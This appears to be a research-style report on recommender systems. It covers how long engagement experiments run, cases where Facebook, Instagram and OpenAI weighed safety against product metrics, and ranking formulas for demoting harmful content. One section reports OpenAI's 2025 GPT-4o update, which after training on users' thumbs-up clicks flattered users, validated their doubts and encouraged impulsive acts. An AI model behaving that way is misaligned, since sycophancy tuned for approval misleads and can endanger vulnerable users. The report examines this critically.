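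*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the change to the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked. Good ones made people more likely to click in future, and poor ones made them less likely. Google later halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

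Facebook found a similar delay with notifications. In a test lasting more than a year, it sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users at first spent less time on Facebook, but after a year they were spending more than the control group.

An internal Meta presentation from May 2020 showed only the initial drop in use. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, one slide had an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". The presentation concerned teenagers on Instagram, who may respond differently, and the slide may well have been right about the first few weeks.

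Sending fewer notifications doesn't always reduce engagement, even temporarily. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram began choosing notifications by how much they changed what a user did, rather than how likely the user was to click. Instagram sent far fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

### What a longer test can still miss

Some errors remain however long a test runs, because they come from changing the product for only some of its users.

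An experiment can give the wrong answer when friends in different test groups affect each other. Suppose removing a pattern directly reduces a user's activity by 1%, and would reduce it by another 1% if all their friends had the change too, because the friends would write fewer replies. A company tests the removal on a random 10% of users. On average, a tenth of each user's friends are in the treated group, so activity falls by 1.1% among treated users and 0.1% among untreated users. The test measures a 1% loss, but a full launch would reduce activity by 2%. The error can also favour keeping the pattern. If removing it makes people kinder to their friends, the untreated group gets some of the benefit and the test understates it.

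A small test also leaves out any improvement in what creators post, because someone who makes clickbait still gets the usual traffic from the 90% of users outside the test. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues this matters a great deal for services that rely on unpaid work. He thinks Facebook drove away good creators partly by letting copied posts spread, and that later attempts to attract creators with money often backfired.

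The recommender also adapts. When software steered automated YouTube viewers away from harmful videos, YouTube began to recommend fewer such videos, so removing a harmful pattern may have a larger effect after the system has retrained. Retraining can also work against the purpose of a change.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night use of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

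From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped once a user received one reminder, so it changed at most about one in 400 of a typical user's daily videos. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the control group.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18%. The effects shrank after the campaign ended but lasted for weeks. The researchers' weekly estimates, which are slightly lower for the campaign itself, were:

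| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 3 weeks later | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | no clear effect |

The late-night effect stays well outside the range of chance. The later figures for total use are less certain, since each is at most about twice its standard error.

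Luo and colleagues think the reminders accidentally revealed some users' interest in celebrity content to the recommender. It had been showing these users less of that content than they wanted, so it had little evidence of their interest. When they responded to the reminders, the system updated its estimate of their interests and gave them feeds they found harder to leave.

Their main evidence is that the mix of videos the platform offered changed and remained different for eight weeks after the boost ended. Games gained 3.9% in share and anime 2.5%, while news, cars and books lost share. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans were getting before the experiment. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same. That counts against the idea that the celebrities simply made people like the app more.

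The reminders might instead have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. If so, users should have become more likely to watch the celebrity-related videos they were offered. Users did become slightly more likely to watch offered videos, but this happened in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. The researchers see this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category.

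This evidence is suggestive but doesn't settle the cause. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games, which is odd if the system had learned that users liked celebrities. People may also watch different things at 3 a.m., so if the reminders kept them up for some other reason, their average feed would shift towards late-night material even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them. The researchers also expected the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

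The size of the effect is also surprising. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole effect came through the reminders, one clip of less than about thirty seconds nearly doubled late-night use among people who received it because of the experiment. Among users who had not been on the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use fell by about 2%, as the campaign intended, but this drop is barely distinguishable from noise.

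A platform could test the explanation by keeping the responses of a random half of the treated users out of the recommender's training data. If late-night use stayed high only among the users whose responses were included, the recommender's learning would be the cause.

A one-week test would have shown that the reminders increased use, but it would have overstated the lasting effect. The company might also have assumed that ending the campaign would undo the increase.

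### Does safety pay in the long run?

The Google and Facebook results support a hopeful argument that companies lose engagement by removing harmful patterns only because they measure it too soon. Two experiments described by Cunningham and colleagues come closer to testing this:

- Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer of its quality measures. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years they were less active than other users.
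- YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

The measures that mattered most in the Facebook test targeted clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Like tabloid videos, these attract clicks and then disappoint users. Users would plausibly tire of them gradually, as Google's users tired of bad advertisements.

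Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as spam, scams and misleading headlines, from sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and extremely partisan politics. Both often get high engagement, but he writes that removing low-quality content usually helps long-run retention, while removing sensitive content often hurts it. Users who enjoy a hostile post may not feel disappointed later, so they may have no reason to use the platform less.

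He also expresses the argument as a set of correlations, and here the case is less clear. He puts the correlation between sensitivity and retention at zero. But according to his formula, whether a ranking based on engagement should reward or penalise sensitive posts to maximise retention depends on the sign of:

(sensitivity–retention correlation) − (sensitivity–engagement correlation) × (engagement–retention correlation)

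Suppose the last two correlations are 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.2. If the first is zero, subtracting 0.2 gives −0.2, and a small penalty on sensitive posts would increase retention, because sensitive posts would do less to bring people back than other posts with the same predicted engagement. A small penalty would reduce retention only if the first correlation were above 0.2. His two claims can both be true if platforms already penalise sensitive posts by more than the amount that maximises retention, so that any further penalty would reduce it.

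There is little public evidence on sensitive content. The only experiment Cunningham cites on what platforms lose by removing it is an early version of the six-week study that hid toxic posts, and he found its results odd. Otherwise, he appears to rely on his knowledge of the industry. He says the effects on retention are typically around 0.1% or less, so even if removing sensitive content lowers retention, it may not lower it by much.

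Cunningham and colleagues are more optimistic in their later workshop paper about the effect of quality measures on retention. Their definition of quality includes scores for toxicity and nudity, but the two reversals above involved clickbait, ad farms and tabloid videos. Those reversals are weak evidence that removing abuse would have the same effect.

Losses can also grow over time. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the service had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 experiment, the average loss over three months was 20%. The comparison is rough because the two feeds differed, but a ten-day test would probably have badly understated the loss.

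Removing friend suggestions could also reduce engagement more over time, because each accepted suggestion can give two people a reason to come back for years. None of these long tests removed suggestions that connect adults with children. Even if a company could measure retention perfectly, it might find no commercial reason to remove those suggestions, since the adult may be a satisfied user and the child may stay because all their friends are on the app.

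## What did companies do when safety and product metrics conflicted?

A company that knows how much removing a harmful pattern would lower its product metrics must still decide whether to remove it, and few of these decisions become public. Four of the best documented come from Facebook, Instagram and OpenAI. In each case, some of the company's staff had noticed a problem before executives decided.

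### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passively consumed videos and articles. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and warned that time spent on Facebook would fall. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, the company also had a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

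Facebook measured its new goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in points. A like earned one point, a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If a tenth of those comments counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 48,000 likes.

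BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. The parties' accounts support the idea that creators respond to the ranking score, although they are self-reported.

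The new ranking worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But many users surveyed that summer felt their feeds had got worse.

Facebook's data scientists later focused on "downstream MSI", the part of the score that gave a post credit for the comments and shares it was likely to attract as it passed along a chain of reshares. Suppose a post earns 2 points for the viewer's own likely reactions and 6 for predicted comments and shares further down the chain. Removing the downstream credit cuts its score from 8 to 2, which ranks it below a friend's holiday photo that scores 5 without any downstream credit.

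Early tests of this removal reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook applied it to posts about civic matters and health. Some staff wanted to extend it to all posts, partly because the software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence, according to a leaked Facebook planning note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*. The note describes a one-month test of three ways to slow harmful resharing, including this one. The team would judge them by their effects on inflammatory content and misinformation, but also on MSI and "sessions", the number of times people open Facebook.

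Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took the proposal to Zuckerberg in April 2020. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it but didn't think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition was very hard to meet because the downstream credit existed to increase comments and shares, which earned MSI points. If the credit worked at all, removing it would lower MSI, even if all the lost comments were insults. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how large a loss Facebook expected.

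Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimised system in some way, and that the company had an integrity team to find and limit such problems. A spokesman said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Backstrom said that in 2021 Facebook had reduced the weight of predicted comments and shares on political posts because, for sensitive subjects, the disadvantages of relying on engagement were greater than the benefits.

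Facebook (2021) told US senators in written answers that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Stepanov's proposal concerned the opposite case, a change that might reduce both.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and ranked those posts lower in the feed, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020).

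The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so the team tried a second version that covered more posts but demoted each of them less. This version left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook adopted it.

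The way ranking works may explain why the second version reduced engagement less. A demoted post loses its place only to a post that beats its reduced score. If the system multiplies a score of 1.0 by 0.8, the replacement must score at least 0.8, so the swap loses at most 0.2 points of predicted engagement. With a factor of 0.2, the swap can lose up to 0.8 points. A mild demotion therefore limits the loss from each swap, but it leaves in place the bad posts that are much more engaging than anything else the system could show, and these may be the ones that reach the most people.

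Roose and colleagues don't name the executives who approved the weaker version. They also give no figures for the lost sessions or the remaining bad posts, so we can't tell whether Facebook gave up a large safety gain to avoid a tiny loss. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the Times had no authority over such decisions.

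Political considerations also appear to have mattered. Facebook employees proposed demoting "hate bait", posts that follow the rules but attract many hateful comments. Facebook did this only in groups. Two people told the Times that the policy team had found a wider version would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this. He said a wider version could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could get a page demoted by filling it with abuse. A leaked internal memo by Facebook staff also suggests that politics played a part, since it describes policy staff routinely reviewing significant changes to ranking.

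Facebook could also act quickly when it considered the danger urgent. Days after the November 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's secret quality scores for news publishers, which made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", although they didn't know how it would affect time spent on Facebook. Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent. Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, later said in an interview transcribed by Media Matters that Facebook had kept most of its exceptional election measures until the inauguration in January 2021 and had made a few permanent.

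### Private accounts for teenagers

If a teenager's Instagram account is private, only approved followers can see what they post. The setting had long existed, but few young people look for such settings. Only 0.08% used an optional tool that limited comments and messages from strangers. Most teenagers would therefore get the protection only if accounts were private by default.

The fullest account of how Meta chose that default is in the school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, which became public in November 2025. It quotes years of internal discussion:

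| Date | Proposal or forecast | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | A researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default. The growth team expected this to "smash engagement". | Put off the decision |
| Spring 2020 | The growth team forecast a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. | Created no new defaults |
| August 2020 | The growth team forecast 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years. | Did not launch |
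| 2021 | A reduced version covered new users under 16. | Showed them a screen with "private" already selected |
| Late 2024 | Teen Accounts covered existing users too. | Made teenagers' accounts private by default |

In August 2020, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching. Only the growth team opposed it, and leadership followed its advice. One employee later called the effect on growth "shockingly" large.

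Meta also forecast that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. Combined with the spring forecast, that is about 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented for each monthly user lost in the first year. The comparison is crude because an unwanted interaction can be anything from spam to a sexual approach.

The school districts multiply the daily figure of 5.4 million by 365 and conclude that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". But they first describe the daily figure only as unwanted interactions, so some may have come from other teenagers. The yearly total also assumes that the daily number stayed the same.

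An internal note from April 2020 defended the decision by arguing that new users form good relationships with people they don't yet know, and that stricter defaults would prevent some of these. The districts quote leadership asking for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made", so the note is poor evidence of Meta's reasons. The argument still has some merit, because friends are harder to find when their accounts are private.

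The partial launch in 2021 had gaps. Meta also announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them, but in February 2022 staff found that adults were still sending half of the message requests that teenagers received. Some senders had given no age, and others outside the US had said they were teenagers.

When Instagram launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, Mosseri said it had felt strange to have the same system for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old (Axios, *Instagram overhauls teen accounts with sweeping privacy, age-verification changes*, 2024). In *Instagram’s Teen Safety Act*, Peers welcomed the change but noted that it had taken years of lawsuits, state laws and a threatened act of Congress. Meta's internal forecasts from 2024 are not public, so we can't tell whether the company expected a smaller loss than before or had become more willing to accept one.

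It is also unclear whether the forecast was right. Daily teenage users in developed countries fell by 3.9% from late 2023, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in YPulse's *Internal documents reveal Instagram is struggling to win back teens* (2025). That is more than the forecast 2.2%, but the period began almost a year before Teen Accounts launched. In its documents, the company also blamed content that lagged behind TikTok's trends and a lingering "pressure to be perfect". Another problem it listed, that 60% of teenagers added nobody on their first day, does fit the growth team's worry.

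Meta rejected the accusations in the filing as selective readings of its documents, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk accuses Meta of leniency after court filings reveal 17-strike threshold* (2025). In August 2026, at a trial of claims by four US states, Mosseri defended the company more broadly, testifying that there are "no silver bullets" and that it has "to do many things that add up" (Michigan Public, 2026). Meta also cites a survey it commissioned in which 94% of US parents called Teen Accounts helpful. But Béjar and Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 safety features in 2025 and found 64% ineffective or no longer available, as After Babel reports.

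Instagram's "Take a Break" feature prompts people to stop after a long session. Instagram launched it as an option that users had to turn on, and very few teenagers did. Meta has turned it on by default since launching Teen Accounts, according to Fortune (2026). A witness named Volichenko testified that leadership had not approved a default "Quiet Mode" for younger teenagers. He said turning such features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement, SBS reports.

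### ChatGPT's agreeable update

OpenAI faced a similar choice with ChatGPT, which has no feed. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

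OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by having the model write answers, rating them and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Giving user approval more weight can lead a model to flatter people even if nobody intended it to. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

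OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) put more of the blame on user approval in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested several candidate versions on a small share of users. The version that staff called HH clearly performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day. But the team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought that HH felt off because it praised users and prolonged conversations too eagerly. OpenAI's launch process included no formal test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against the good metrics. The company chose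 HH based on the metrics and later called this "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but OpenAI's version makes the problem sound harder to notice.

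Users complained almost immediately about the GPT-4o update. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to consider blocking a launch because of a model's personality, even when A/B results look good.

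The withdrawal was only a partial fix, because the restored March version was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, since some of those people might have become ill anyway.

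A feed chooses among posts that other people have written, so it can drop one and show the next. ChatGPT writes each reply itself, and its flattery is a tendency across millions of them, so OpenAI had to change the model's training or instructions. On a feed, a user who ignores angry posts may see fewer of them, but in April 2025 everyone got a default ChatGPT model shaped partly by other people's approval, even if they had never given feedback themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default could not suit all of its 500 million weekly users.

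That uniformity probably helped expose the fault quickly, because many people noticed the same change over the same weekend. People would be less likely to notice a feed that harms a few users through their personal recommendations. But chats are private, and OpenAI was not yet searching them for signs of distress, so it did not know how often the more serious conversations happened.

The conflict returned within months. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering, and many users complained that it was cold. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI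 Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposted by Low (2025). One person who had worked on GPT-4o said training on such signals had given daily use a "'wow' bump".

OpenAI says it now balances users' feedback with expert review and safety tests. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, some of whom were deeply attached to it. Fortune (2026) estimates that share at 100,000 people.

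### Losses that companies accepted

Companies sometimes accept lower engagement. In late 2017, Facebook began showing fewer viral videos, and people spent about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site (Facebook, 2018), or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. In the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg put the loss at roughly 5% of time spent, which is ten times the half-percent differences that product teams often work for. Facebook announced the loss voluntarily. The quarter's financial results still beat expectations, according to the BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online*.

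Facebook gave up time spent partly to protect other forms of engagement, commenting and posting, which it regarded as vital to its future. Its staff thought professionally made videos were part of the reason people were doing less of both. In an internal training video quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, an employee made both a moral and a commercial argument, adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

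YouTube made a similar trade-off in 2012, when it began to reward watch time as well as clicks. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's account of its recommendation system. The company judged that viewers would get more value from videos they actually watched.

YouTube's 2019 decision came closer to a safety measure. It began recommending fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. Human evaluators rated videos against published guidelines, and YouTube trained software to apply their judgements to the rest. In the United States, people spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The videos stayed on the site, and YouTube said when announcing the change that it would affect less than 1% of the site's content.

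The 70% figure measures how well the removal worked, but YouTube hasn't published the effect on total watch time, and people presumably watched something else instead. YouTube also gives reasons to expect a small loss. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, and YouTube says it has no evidence that these videos are more engaging than others on average. For example, it says flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos that say the earth is round. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a video can have few viewers overall and still hold the attention of the people it is recommended to. Zuckerberg described that kind of engagement when he said that it rises as content approaches the line of what is allowed.

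### A loss with an owner

In the decisions that went against safety, the loss from removing a harmful pattern was specific and soon visible, and a team was responsible for it. Instagram's growth team, for example, could estimate how many users it would lose. The harm was spread over millions of teenagers, and much of it fell on families and schools, whose losses don't appear in company accounts. In July 2020, an employee who asked what Meta was doing about child grooming was told that child safety was "an explicit non-goal this half", according to the New Mexico complaint quoted by Fortune (2024).

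The Instagram case suggests that better measurement would not solve this, because Meta also had a forecast of the harm, and five teams argued for acting on it. The 5.4 million unwanted interactions carried less weight than daily users, a figure that executives followed closely. An employee quoted in the school districts' brief similarly complained that surveys didn't have "a level playing ground" with figures such as sessions. Mosseri has called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). He has a point, since people misremember and not everyone answers. But if surveys are the main evidence of a harm, a company that discounts them will tend to find the engagement figures more convincing.

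Some rules further biased the comparison against safety features. Meta treated "Take a Break" as a "one-way door" because withdrawing it after launch would look bad, so the team couldn't test it as a default. This caution makes sense for the company's reputation, but it leaves the most protective version of a feature least likely to produce evidence in its favour.

A safety guardrail can still permit gradual harm. The districts cite a technical document that allowed a ranking change to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers, compared with 0.1% for everyone. Meta's expert conceded that this could plausibly give teenagers less protection than they should have. The looser limit may have an innocent explanation, because figures for a smaller group are noisier, so a stricter limit would block more harmless changes. But if a hundred changes each used the full 0.24%, the measured harm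 would rise by 27%.

Companies acted when something changed the trade-off between safety and product metrics. Facebook adopted the "bad for the world" model once a version of it did not visibly hurt those metrics. Zuckerberg could accept a 5% drop in time spent because he had changed the goal himself. Public ridicule did OpenAI immediate harm, which it had to weigh against the gain in daily use. Teen Accounts followed years of legal and political pressure.

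A more generous reading of the refusals is that executives weighed the harm and judged the benefits to be greater, since people can also be worse off when they leave a platform or lose a friendship. Documents about metrics can't rule that out. But the condition reported in Stepanov's memo didn't account for how much harm a change would prevent per point of MSI lost, so it would have blocked even a very beneficial change.

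### Which decisions leave a trail

Most of this evidence became public because an unhappy employee leaked it or a lawyer thought it would help win a case. Leaks and court records are unlikely to include harmful patterns that a company removed without an argument. We therefore can't use these four decisions, three of them by one company, to estimate how often companies put product metrics ahead of safety. Meta may also look worse than its rivals partly because outsiders have seen more of its documents.

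At the trial in August 2026, an Instagram design director acknowledged that a slide in a presentation for leadership had been edited to remove a figure showing that teenagers saw 1.5 times as much bullying, suicide, hate, nudity and violence as adults. When Meta's lawyer questioned him, he said that the figure appeared on a different slide, according to The Jerusalem Post. Someone who had seen only the first slide would have suspected concealment.

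The school districts' brief needs similar care, because they filed it to keep their case going. In the 2026 *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge refused to end one district's case before trial. That ruling means the dispute deserved a trial, but it doesn't confirm the districts' version of events. Google, another defendant, called the allegations "simply not true", according to POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to*.

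The companies' own accounts are selective too. Facebook told investors that it had lost 50 million hours of use, but its 2020 decision not to accept a drop in sessions became public only because a newspaper reported it.

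## How can a harmful pattern be taken out of a ranking system, and with what errors?

A company that has decided to remove a harmful pattern still needs a rule that its software can apply to millions of posts. The simplest rule is to estimate how likely each post is to cause harm and subtract a penalty from its ranking score:

new score = ranking score − λ × predicted probability of harm

The company chooses λ (lambda), which sets how heavily harm counts. The pleasant Post A and the angry Post B had ranking scores of 0.55 and 1.69. Suppose a model estimates their chances of causing harm at 0.01 and 0.20. If λ is 3, B still ranks first, with a score of 1.09 to A's 0.52. If λ is 6, both score 0.49, and at any higher value A ranks first.

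In that example, a like earned 1 point and a share earned 30, so a λ of 6 makes one instance of harm cancel out six likes, or a fifth of a share. A company that saw the trade-off in these terms might want a much larger λ.

The penalty also allows high engagement to outweigh a post's harm. With λ at 6, a post as harmful as B but with a ranking score of 5 would still score 3.8 after the penalty and rank above both posts. A filter prevents this by excluding from recommendations any post whose harm is above a cut-off, whatever its ranking score. Instagram's policies make some sensationalist or misleading posts ineligible for recommendation, according to members of its policy staff writing in Lawfare.

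### A price on harm or a limit on it

A company can instead limit the total harm it expects its recommendations to cause. If a feed has 100 slots for posts like A or B, and the average predicted harm must not exceed 0.05, it can include up to 21 posts like B.

The two approaches differ most when the content changes. Suppose λ is 8, so that the feed contains only posts like A, and then an election raises B's ranking score to 2.5. After the penalty, B now scores 0.90 and A scores 0.47, so B ranks first although it is no less harmful than before. Predicted harm rises from 1 case per 100 views to 20. Under the limit, the feed would still include only 21 posts like B, but the company would lose 1.95 points for each one held back, instead of 1.14. Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to tax each tonne of pollution or cap the total.

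A limit on the average can leave a few people badly exposed. If one user in twenty saw only posts like B and everyone else saw only posts like A, the average would be about 0.02, well within the limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it.

Data can't determine what λ or the limit should be. An experiment can show how many comments a company loses for each case of harassment it prevents, but not how many comments preventing a case is worth. Choosing a limit involves the same judgement, even if nobody states it as a number. In the original 100-slot feed, the company gives up 1.14 points for every 0.19 of predicted harm it avoids, which implies that avoiding one unit of predicted harm is worth 6 points.

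Leaving harm out of the formula sets λ to zero, which is also a value judgement. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, "Not making a choice is still a choice." Whether a company may make this choice for its users is a question about paternalism.

### Signals other than engagement

A company needs more than click data to predict harm. Cunningham and colleagues say that most platforms give substantial weight to measures of quality, such as ratings by paid reviewers or by models trained on those ratings. These measures seem to limit the spread of untrustworthy content. In the 2020 experiments with chronological feeds, which removed quality measures along with engagement ranking, the share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

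Surveys can pick up reactions that a reviewer wouldn't know about. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it expected users to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But the answers depend on the wording. For example, people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

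A company can also test survey questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. In such cases, the company makes much of the value judgement when it chooses the question.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive", but Meta's researchers have published two large tests. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the video they had just been shown. They then trained a model to estimate *p*, the chance of a favourable answer, and adjusted each video's score:

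- If *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus.
- If *p* is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − *p*), where β is a number the company chooses.
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

The team set the lower threshold so that about 60% of demotions would be correct. The other 40% would affect videos that the viewer wanted more of. The formula reduces the effect of these mistakes, because a video with a *p* of 0.36 loses a fifteenth as much as one with a *p* of 0.08. In a 14-day test, reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%, while sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

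In the other test, viewers were surveyed on how well a video matched their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that using predicted survey answers raised total engagement by 5.2% among more than 10 million users, but reduced rule violations by only 0.34%. An interest survey isn't designed to find harm, and a video about extreme dieting may perfectly match the interests of someone with an eating disorder.

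Users also complain without being asked. Facebook found that it could use signals such as clicks on the "X" that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike, and so reduce viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. But complaints are rare, and people sometimes report posts to silence an opponent. Cunningham and colleagues say that some platforms limit how much such signals count, and that platforms have explored giving each user a trust score.

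Another signal is approval from people who usually disagree with each other, which researchers call "bridging". In 2020, Facebook found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher in quality than those that attracted only one side.

Promoting constructive posts may not be enough by itself, though. Stray and colleagues reduced polarisation with a ranking that promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and also demoted toxic posts. To demote them, it subtracted the average score for traits such as insults and moral outrage, a penalty with λ set at 1. A version without the penalty had no significant effect on polarisation, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

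### Withholding credit from quick reactions

X's ranking score is a sum, so enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that this favours posts that link to unreliable websites, because people often share them without much thought. Among posts about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, they found that replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes for posts linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46% for posts linking to mainstream news.

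Their proposal, published in September 2026, is a gate that lowers a post's score unless the system expects enough thoughtful responses, by which they mean replies and quote posts:

new score = ranking score × gate

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − θ)/s))

Here T is the part of the ranking score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate opens. In an invented example, two posts both have a ranking score of 2, but one gets 1.5 points from predicted replies and quotes and the other gets 0.5. If θ is 1 and s is 0.25, the gates are 0.88 and 0.12, which gives new scores of 1.76 and 0.24 without anyone having to judge whether either post is true.

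Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking method and simulated how posts would spread with the gate. With θ set to 2, posts linking to unreliable sites lost about 8% of their share of exposure. They also tested 2,083 changes to the weights on likes, replies and other interactions, and 74% of these helped unreliable sources relative to mainstream ones.

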